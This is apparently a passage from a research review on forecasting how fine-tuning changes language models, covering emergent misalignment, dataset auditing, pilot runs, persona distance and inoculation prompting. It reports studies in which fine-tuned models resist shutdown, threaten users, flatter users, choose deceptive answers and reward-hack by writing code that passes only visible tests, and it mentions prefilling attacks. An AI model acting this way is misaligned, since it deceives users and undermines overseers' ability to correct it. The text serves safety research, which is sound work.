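- **The rise is statistically significant.** The test compares each question's score before and after training, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.
- **The rise is larger than harmless training would cause.** The researchers fine-tuned the same model on the six accurate datasets and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting changes. The rise has to exceed μ + Kσ. They chose K for each model so that harmless datasets would pass this threshold no more than about 5% of the time.

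Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of deceptive choices by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If K is 2, the threshold is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 points. A statistically significant rise of 2 points would count as emergence, but a rise of 1 point would not, even if it were significant.

The second condition is useful because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model a little. But a behavior can meet this condition with only a small rise, so a high forecast probability does not imply a high behavior rate. Some models hardly change after harmless training, so their thresholds are close to zero, and in 15% of the emerged cases outside the harmless datasets the rise was less than 1 point.

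The held-out test set has 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets, and the failure emerged in 95 (22%).

### Asking a model for a forecast

The simplest method is to ask an AI model for the probability that a failure will emerge after training. The prompt contains a definition of the failure, ten sample questions, 100 training examples, the rule for deciding whether the failure has emerged, and a description of the target model, including how often it showed the failure before training.

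| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model, prompted | 0.553 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models, also given results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four-signal forecaster | 0.801 |

Most of the 17 frontier models that Chen and colleagues prompted were not much better than random guessing. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. On the version of the test in which half the cases are failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The researchers also varied the number of training examples in the prompt for two of the models. Both had their best Brier scores with 100 examples and slightly worse ones with 200 or 350.

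Models have shown no obvious advantage in forecasting how fine-tuning will change them, though they might be expected to know something about themselves that an outside forecaster doesn't. Self-forecasts scored below chance, but this is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because the target models were less capable than the frontier models and may just be worse at forecasting. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports a similar test, in which three models predicted how fine-tuning them on one trait would change another. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with the real effects, while Claude's forecasts of such effects reached 0.21 to 0.35. Effects measured in other fine-tuned models predicted the real effects better than any of Claude's forecasts did.

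Precedents also helped in AlignmentForecastBench. Three frontier models scored 0.57 to 0.64 without them and 0.72 to 0.76 with a table of results from weaker models trained on the same data. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table. One measured result was more useful than hundreds of extra training examples, although getting that result requires fine-tuning a model on the data first.

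### Four signals and a logistic regression

Chen and colleagues got their best forecasts by splitting the question into parts. Their forecaster combines four signals, all available before the target model is trained on the new dataset:

- **The failure's base rate (α)** is how often the failure emerged across the earlier training runs used to build the forecaster.
- **The push toward this failure (γ)** comes from reading the data. An AI auditor, GPT-5, searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any corrupting patterns. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the examples, then scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model toward the failure. The forecaster uses the average of five readings.
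- **The push toward misbehavior in general (B)** is the dataset's highest γ for any of the failures.
- **The starting rate (b)** is how often the target model chooses the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these signals into a probability. It measures each one in standard deviations from its average in the training data, multiplies it by a fitted weight, and adds the results:

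z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here are four invented cases:

| Case | α | γ | B | b | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average dataset, average failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Corrupting dataset, average failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.07 | 48% |
| Corrupting dataset, common failure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Corrupting dataset, rare failure | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.03 | 26% |

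Across the training data, γ and B have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate their effects, and removing γ leaves the AUROC at 0.80. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that pushing a model toward deception makes deception less likely. The large weight on B reflects the kind of broad spread seen in emergent misalignment. Models trained on datasets with a higher B tended to show more kinds of failure, with a correlation of 0.79.

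### How much of the accuracy comes from reading?

The four-signal forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its Brier score was 0.134. A forecaster that always answered 0.22 would score 0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22², or about 0.172, so the four signals lower the Brier score by about a fifth.

Much of that improvement doesn't require reading the data. Given only the failure's base rate and the model's starting rate, the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.736 and a Brier score of 0.148. It ranked cases better than any of the prompted frontier models, even though they were shown 100 training examples and it was shown none. Adding the auditor's scores accounts for a little over a third of the total improvement in the Brier score.

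Reading the data helps more when a developer wants to know which dataset is likely to cause a particular failure. The base rate is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC within a single failure mode is exactly 0.5. Adding the starting rate raises this to 0.70, and adding the auditor's scores raises it to 0.79. When the question is which failures a given dataset will cause, the AUROC is 0.84 with or without the auditor's scores. The failures that dangerous datasets cause are mostly the ones that emerge easily anyway.

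The starting rate is the only input to the forecaster that differs between models, and its effect is small enough that it may be due to chance. Yet up to 40% of the variation in outcomes depends on the particular pairing of model and dataset, although that figure includes measurement noise. The forecaster would therefore probably miss cases where the same data corrupts one model but not another.

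The regression was also important for getting the probabilities right. When Chen and colleagues gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them, its AUROC was 0.785, almost as high as the regression's. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than it would have scored by answering 0.22 for every case. A developer could use its forecasts to decide which cases to investigate first, but not as probabilities.

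The score of 0.801 is less certain than it would be with 426 independent test questions, because the questions come from only 27 fine-tuned models and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat. The reported standard error gives a range of 0.774 to 0.827, but it treats the questions as independent. In 200 repetitions with randomly chosen held-out models and datasets, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. This wider range is a better guide for a developer with one new dataset. All the tests used supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so accuracy on larger datasets or with reinforcement learning is unknown.

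### Removing the examples that raise the forecast

Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to clean datasets. In each round, the system estimates the risk of every failure and explains which patterns in the data are responsible. A classifier then reads each example alongside this explanation and removes any that show a flagged failure. The rounds continue until no failure has a higher predicted risk than it would after harmless training.

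The researchers first tried the classifier on a mixture whose bad examples they already knew. Half of the examples were harmless, a quarter contained sycophantic business advice, and a quarter contained deliberately poor coding help. Without the forecast, the classifier caught 2% of the poor coding help. More neutral instructions raised this to 9%, and adding the forecast raised it to 21%, though the classifier still missed most of these examples.

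The system then removed 244 of 1,000 real UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter. As a control, the researchers removed 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning on each version raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 15 failures, with any fall counted as zero.

| Model | All conversations | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
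|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Forecast-based removal helped the small Qwen model, but random removal worked better for GPT-4.1. Random removal also doubled the small Qwen model's misalignment, for no obvious reason. Results may vary this much between training runs, and if so, the smaller differences in the table mean little. The original dataset had few harmful effects to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic advice, forecast-based removal reduced the added misalignment by 26% in the small Qwen model and 59% in Nemotron, and both reductions were statistically significant.

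The benefit was even less clear in realistic conversations. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model talks with the target model and another rates how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. They ran 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns for each version of GPT-4.1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average concern |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.82 |
| All conversations | 2.95 |
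| Removal by a classifier without the forecast | 2.94 |
| Forecast-based removal | 2.91 |
| Half the conversations removed at random | 3.04 |

The difference of 0.04 between forecast-based removal and no removal is indistinguishable from zero. The only method that forecast-based removal significantly outperformed was deleting half the data at random. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, it showed no benefit over leaving the data alone. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, and this experiment gives little evidence that lowering its forecasts makes a model behave better in conversation.

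### Can researchers do better than AI models?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested people and AI models on the same datasets. The research organization Transluce released the collection of 6,575 small datasets. Training a small Qwen model on any one of them raised the rate of at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many look ordinary. One contains everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

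The researchers recruited 25 people who work in machine learning and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each prediction, they saw ten examples from a dataset, could choose to see all 150 or so, and picked which of the eight behaviors the dataset would cause. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and looked beyond the first ten examples about a third of the time.

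| Scoring rule | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior it was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues adopted the first rule after the study, when they found that many datasets caused several of the eight behaviors. The rule makes guessing much easier. Resisting shutdown rose in 67% of the datasets, so anyone who always chose it would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the human researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behavior a dataset was selected for, it often chose resisting shutdown, and most of the extra correct answers it got under the first rule came from this choice. Its 57% under the stricter rule is therefore better evidence that it could connect particular datasets with particular effects.

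The researchers were right more often when they said they were more confident, so they were not just guessing. They also tended to struggle with the same datasets as the AI models. Their accuracy was 24 points above chance on the datasets that were easiest for a group of three AI models and only 5 points above chance on the hardest. The AI models also missed many effects. All three chose the wrong behavior for 20% of the datasets in the full collection, and larger models were not always more accurate.

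GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' study but performed at chance on the balanced version of AlignmentForecastBench, probably because the questions differed. Ye and colleagues' questions presupposed that every dataset had an effect, so the model only had to choose the most likely effect. In AlignmentForecastBench, it had to judge whether fine-tuning would increase a particular failure in a particular model more than harmless training would, and many of the correct answers were "no". A developer screening a new dataset faces the second kind of question, because most ordinary datasets may have no serious side effect.

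### Do the same datasets affect other models?

Reading the data would be of limited use if a side effect depended mainly on the model, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and three Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. The behavior rose significantly in all five models in 72% of cases. That share was 85% for datasets that produced a nineteenth-century persona and 55% for those that encouraged drunk driving.

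The effects that were hardest to predict were also less consistent across models. Of the datasets whose behavior the group of three AI models identified correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those where none of the three did. Forecasts based only on the data should therefore be most reliable for effects that are already fairly easy to see.

The 72% figure suggests that many side effects depend more on the data than on the model, but the bar for counting an effect was low. One dataset of ordinary questions counted as making the model threaten users because 3 of 96 test answers contained threats. In one of those answers, the model more or less repeated back a user's threat to report the assistant over a recipe. A small model that has lost track of who is speaking could do this without any hostile tendency. Some datasets also failed to produce the same effect when the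 researchers trained on them again.

Some of the consistency between models may come from fine-tuning in general. Ye and colleagues compared each model with its original version but, unlike AlignmentForecastBench, did not control for the effects of harmless training. They suspect that models resisted shutdown so often because fine-tuning made them more willing to engage with the questions instead of giving a standard disclaimer. If so, many different datasets would cause the same change in many different models, and a reader would not find the cause in the examples.

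### Learning from past experiments

Forecasting a side effect is a special case of predicting how an experiment will turn out, and AI models have become better at predicting experiments after training on past results. Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older ideas and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning.

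The untrained models' score of 52% may reflect some real ability, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. Each model answered twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and both answers had to be correct. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, not the 50% expected from a single choice between two options.

They also asked human experts about 45 of the pairs. A majority vote of five experts on each topic was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's advantage is uncertain. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which the system could not have seen before, it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time.

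*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar improvement in a much smaller model. After fine-tuning on about 10,600 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

In all three projects, training a model on outcomes alone worked better than training it to reason before forecasting. Wen and colleagues got 77% accuracy with outcomes alone and 48% with reasoning that GPT-4.1 had generated itself. Mule and colleagues got 77.1% with outcomes alone and 71.4% with reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained Inkling, its AUROC was 0.682 with outcomes alone and 0.542 with its own reasoning. However, they kept only the reasoning that had led to good forecasts. Because Inkling rarely predicted failures correctly,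 failures made up only 12% of the remaining examples, about half their true share, which may have taught the model to underestimate the risk.

Inkling improved less than the models that learned to compare research ideas, perhaps partly because its training data lacked variety. Its thousands of examples described repeated tests of a few dozen datasets at most. Ye and colleagues suggest training forecasters on their collection, which is far more varied. Those forecasters would also need to learn from many harmless datasets, because every dataset in the collection had a side effect in the first model tested.

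## Can a small or simulated training run stand in for the real one?

A developer can predict a dataset's effects by trying a smaller or simulated version of the training and looking at the results, instead of by reading the data. The method that takes the least compute is to put some training examples in the model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. A developer can also train a model to imitate its own fine-tuned copies, or run a pilot, which is real fine-tuning on a smaller model, for fewer steps, or on an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during pretraining). Each substitute differs from the real run in some way, and it is useful only if that difference has little effect on the behavior in question.

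### Training examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and researchers often treat this as a rough approximation of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment seemed to be a case where this approximation fails, because fine-tuning on examples of insecure code produced it, but putting the examples in the prompt did not.

Afonin and colleagues did find the effect with in-context examples later in 2025. In Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, medical and security examples produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code still produced none, so the two findings are consistent for code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a weaker intervention is enough when the examples are closer in meaning to the misaligned behavior.

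The results also depend on how the prompt presents the examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or sports, then asked it 64 broader questions. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. When the same text appeared as earlier prompts and responses, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. Telling the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68% for the finance advice, but had no effect when the documents contained safe advice.

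A developer who uses this kind of rehearsal has to choose a presentation, and that choice can change the forecast from 0% to 68%. Liu and colleagues did not compare these rates with those of fine-tuned models, so their results can't show which presentation forecasts best.

The method can also miss risks entirely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. But other Qwen models do give harmful answers after fine-tuning on similar advice, so a model may refuse to imitate bad examples in its prompt and still learn from them in training. Adding more examples to the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased.

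Testing a new fact in a prompt may overstate how widely a model will apply it after fine-tuning, even though prompting can understate how widely a bad habit will spread. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalize more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information.

### Do prompts predict which traits will change?

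*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* compares several stand-ins with fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured the effects on the other traits. They then tried to produce the same traits with eight examples in the prompt, with a system prompt that asked for the trait, and with reinforcement learning. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and the effects of fine-tuning on other traits.

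| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, chat model | 0.16 |

The base and chat models are the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost any trait moved the chat model back toward the base model. Examples in the prompt may not do this, which could explain why they predicted so little in the chat model. But system prompts don't change the weights either, and they predicted much better, so this is at most part of the explanation.

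A first check with a system prompt takes little compute, but its correlation of 0.58 is less impressive because the average effect of other training runs (fourth row) predicted equally well without any information about the trait being trained. The two figures come from partly different sets of models, and the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so small differences between the correlations mean little.

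A system prompt is also a poor guide to where a trait will appear. Li and colleagues found that harm declined with distance from the training data in fine-tuned models, but not in models that were only prompted to adopt a harmful persona. A developer might learn from a system prompt that dishonesty tends to accompany another trait, but not whether the dishonesty will be stronger in medical or legal answers.

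### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuned answers

In-context learning might imitate fine-tuning better if a model had practiced the imitation. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this idea on 100 domains of slightly harmful advice, including careers, education and finance:

1. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each domain.
2. They asked each copy questions from other domains and recorded its answers.
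3. They gave the original model examples from one domain, followed by a question from another, and trained it to produce the answer that the fine-tuned copy had given.

Suppose the examples contain bad career advice and the question is how much to invest. The original model might refuse to give unethical advice, while the copy trained on the examples recommends putting everything into the stock market. The predictor learns to give the copy's answer.

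The researchers used half of the domains to train the predictor and held out the rest:

| | Question from a training domain | Question from a held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from a training domain | 2,500 pairs, used for training | 2,500 pairs, used for testing |
| Examples from a held-out domain | 2,500 pairs, used for testing | 2,500 pairs, used for testing |

A judge model scored the predicted and real answers for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the scores. They compared the predictor with the original model using ordinary in-context learning. They also compared it with two baselines that drew on the real answers of fine-tuned copies, one using only the domain of the question and the other only the domain of the examples. These baselines resemble the column and row averages of a transfer matrix, so beating both requires learning something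 about how particular domains interact.

The trained predictor had smaller errors than all the baselines in all three groups of test pairs when it was used with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it did worse than both of the baselines based on real answers with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned copies of the smaller model answered almost identically whichever domain they had been trained on, so the predictor had little variation to learn. The failure therefore doesn't show that the method needs a larger model.

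The success at 4 billion parameters is limited for a different reason. All 100 datasets contained the same general kind of bad advice, and a person who saw a few examples could guess that it would spread to other subjects. The method also worked fairly well on personal preferences with a 14-billion-parameter model, but these effects were predictable too. For example, a model trained to prefer a career as an artist was more likely to choose creative activities for handling stress.

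The researchers wanted to test effects that would surprise people, such as a model taking on a historical figure's views after training on harmless facts about him. They couldn't reproduce such effects in models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they had nothing to test the predictor on.

One smaller case suggests that the predictor may struggle outside familiar domains. After training on examples that used old German names for cities now in Poland, a model gave Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The original model, with the examples in its prompt, gave Ukraine and Russia. A predictor trained on unrelated domains gave Belgium and Montenegro, so it correctly predicted that the answers would change but not what they would change to.

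Training such a predictor requires dozens of fine-tuned copies of a model, so it makes most sense for a developer who will fine-tune the same model many times on similar data.

### Shorter pilots

A short pilot can predict how well a model will learn a task. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) used the first 100 steps of each planned training run to take ten measurements, such as how steadily the loss fell. It combined these with 14 properties of the dataset, including its share of near-duplicates. Boosted decision trees, trained on the results of earlier runs, then predicted the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

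| Forecast based on | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the loss from the first 100 steps | 7.4 |
| Dataset properties | 3.5 |
| Measurements from the first 100 steps | 3.4 |
| Results from smaller models | 2.1 |
| Dataset properties and the first 100 steps | 1.5 |

These errors come from 370 held-out runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The accuracy depends on having many precedents, and the researchers carried out more than 1,300 full runs of that model. For a Llama model with 400 runs, the typical error was 5.0 points. Luo and colleagues also warn against using the system as a safety filter, because it does not assess whether the fine-tuned model is safe.

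Results from one fine-tuning run can sometimes help forecast the results of quite different runs. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which training texts a model will memorize. It learns from a single earlier fine-tuning run and uses measurements from the original model, including the effect of one gradient step. It also worked on domains, model families and model sizes other than those it was trained on. Memorization may be easier to forecast than a side effect of fine-tuning because it concerns the training texts themselves, and how hard each text is for the original model already explains much of the outcome.

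Short pilots are less suited to forecasting emergent misalignment because it can appear after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps and checked them every few steps. They looked for the last checkpoint at which each model's alignment did not differ significantly from that of a copy trained on secure code. By then, the models that eventually became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill.

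In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill after 8 steps and was not significantly misaligned, so a pilot of that length would have made the training look effective and safe. By the end of training, its alignment score was 3.1 points lower than that of the copy trained on secure code, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bad medical advice produced misalignment much sooner. All 12 models were significantly misaligned at every checkpoint after step four, so a short pilot would have revealed the problem. The timing for code is less certain. Misalignment was taken to start after the last checkpoint without a significant difference, so one noisy measurement near the end of training can make it seem to start later than it did.

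### Smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models tended to become more misaligned. The correlation between parameter count and severity of misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. A developer who tested the code dataset on an 8-billion-parameter model would have found almost no effect and could have wrongly concluded that the dataset was safe for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1.

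The correlation for code comes from only 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest, including GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate. It doesn't establish a minimum size for the effect, and Li and colleagues studied misalignment from insecure code in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Results for smaller models may differ partly because researchers define the effect differently. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, count only the misalignment beyond what secure code causes.

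One pilot may not predict the result of a second run of the same model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.0 point lower on alignment than its copy trained on secure code with one random seed and 2.1 points lower with another, and only the second difference was statistically significant. A developer should repeat a pilot before concluding that a small effect is absent.

The results of Ye and colleagues and Chen and colleagues suggest that small models are still useful for many datasets. But developers most need a pilot to reveal the side effects that are hardest to foresee, and those recur less reliably across models, so a small pilot is least dependable for predicting them.

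### Earlier checkpoints of the same model

A developer still pretraining a model might test the fine-tuning data on an intermediate checkpoint, which has the same size and architecture as the finished model but may generalize quite differently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining.

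Even neighboring checkpoints can differ sharply. In another test, the researchers showed the 32-billion-parameter model a series of arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem broke the pattern, so the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Pretraining loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer tracking them would not have noticed the change.

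These swings could also help a developer choose a checkpoint. Wen and colleagues selected one checkpoint that did well on their prompt-based tests and one that did poorly, then gave both the same further training, including 1,000 safety examples. They tested the resulting models with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer to a harmful request. The model trained from the better checkpoint scored 53% for resistance, and the other scored 21%. This is only one comparison between two deliberately chosen checkpoints, but it suggests that prompt-based tests, which take little compute, could indicate which checkpoint safety training will generalize best from.

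### Matching the rehearsal to the question

A short run on the real model is a good way to predict how well it will learn the intended task, if the developer has enough earlier runs to interpret the result. For predicting which other traits a dataset may change, fine-tuning another model on the same data gives better evidence than a system prompt, though a prompt can help the developer decide which traits to test first. A trained self-predictor is better suited to screening many similar datasets for one model, especially for predicting whether a behavior will spread between familiar subjects.

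A pilot meant to rule out emergent misalignment should use the finished model and run for as long as the planned training, so it saves little. A smaller or shorter pilot can still reveal a problem. If a small model becomes misaligned after a few steps, the developer has good reason to change the data before training a larger one, but if the small model shows no misalignment, that is only weak evidence that the larger one will be safe.

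## How much do the context and history of training change the reach?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in ChatGPT to the training of one optional personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in playful metaphors. A later analysis linked the habit to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

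The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 also contained many of these words, and that model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

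A behavior can spread beyond its training prompt and still appear mostly under that prompt. If mentions rose from 1% to 10% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would be ten times higher, but mentions would still be 100 times more common with the prompt.

### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some behaviors spread to other prompts and others don't. In its account, a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, also influences its behavior under other prompts. Training should therefore change behavior under many prompts if the training prompt elicits a persona close to the default, but mostly affect a single character if the prompt elicits one very different from it.

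They measure the spread with a quantity called narrowness:

narrowness = behavior rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is the rate of a behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. For example, after training to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so the narrowness was 16.6 points. A value near zero indicates broad spread only if the model has learned the behavior, because a model that never mentions goblins also scores zero.

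The predictor is the training prompt's distance from the default persona in the original model:

1. Put the prompt before each of 10,000 web texts, and record the model's activations at the last input token.
2. Average these activations over the texts, which gives one vector per layer.
3. Repeat both steps without a system prompt.
4. At each of nine middle layers, subtract the cosine similarity of the two vectors from 1, then average the results.

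If the vectors at one layer were (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, and the distance would be 0.04. Zhao and colleagues call these averages persona vectors, but they are not the trait vectors described earlier.

The test of the predictor used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on four behaviors under 15 prompts, which gave 120 models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, praising a user's answer to a math problem, and writing code that passes only the visible tests (a form of reward hacking). The prompts included a string of random characters and personas such as an amnesiac, a secretary and a competitor. The training examples for each behavior stayed the same across prompts, so differences in how far it spread came from the prompt.

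Behaviors spread less when the distance was greater. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The paper's abstract states the relation in reverse, but its results and later experiments consistently support this direction. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few unusual prompts may account for part of the linear fit. Zhao and colleagues caution that the distance can rank training contexts but does not give a calibrated estimate of how far a behavior will spread.

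The training prompt also affected how far emergent misalignment spread. In a separate experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and asked it general questions on other subjects. With "The session number is 849172." as the training prompt, 57.1% of answers were misaligned under that prompt and 48.8% under other prompts. With a training prompt describing an artificial being created by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. A forecast based only on the financial examples would have been the same for both models.

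### Does changing the distance change the spread?

Distant prompts may be unusual in other ways, so a correlation can't show that distance causes narrow spread. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance directly. They used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as it would without a system prompt. They then taught the model each behavior under the Nerdy prompt. For comparison, they trained it to respond as it would under a competitor prompt, and trained two unrelated personas to match each other.

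| First stage of training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated personas matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the Nerdy prompt closer to the default made all three behaviors spread more widely, which is evidence that distance affects how far a behavior spreads. But the distance fell by 94% while the narrowness of goblin mentions fell by only 17%, so something other than distance kept most goblin mentions confined to the Nerdy prompt. The narrowness of sycophancy also fell by 9 points when the distance barely changed, so some of the effect may come from extra training of any kind.

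Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect on later training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught a behavior without a system prompt, then taught it again under a persona prompt. The table gives behavior rates averaged over three persona prompts.

| Training | Goblins, persona prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, persona prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
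| Without a prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Under the persona only | 63.8 | 0.4 | 78.0 | 27.0 |
| Both, in that order | 72.8 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 71.0 |

Persona training alone produced almost no mentions of goblins under other prompts. After the earlier training, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reward hacking is weaker evidence, because most of its spread was already present after the first stage. Training the model to mention goblins first also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

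A developer can also narrow the spread without changing the training examples. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's responses without a system prompt close to the original ones. Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty to confine bad medical advice. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant," the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

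### Prompts that describe the behavior

The effect of a prompt can depend on which behavior the developer plans to train, unlike the distance from the default persona. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with system prompts that asked for an unwanted trait, then tested them without those prompts. When they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers in capitalized Spanish, it learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

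The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. A prompt describing the model's code as often containing subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt describing the trait makes the training responses less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This fits the gradient account, in which examples that are already likely under the model cause only small updates. Tan and colleagues did not measure distances from the default persona, so it is unclear whether distance would have distinguished these two prompts.

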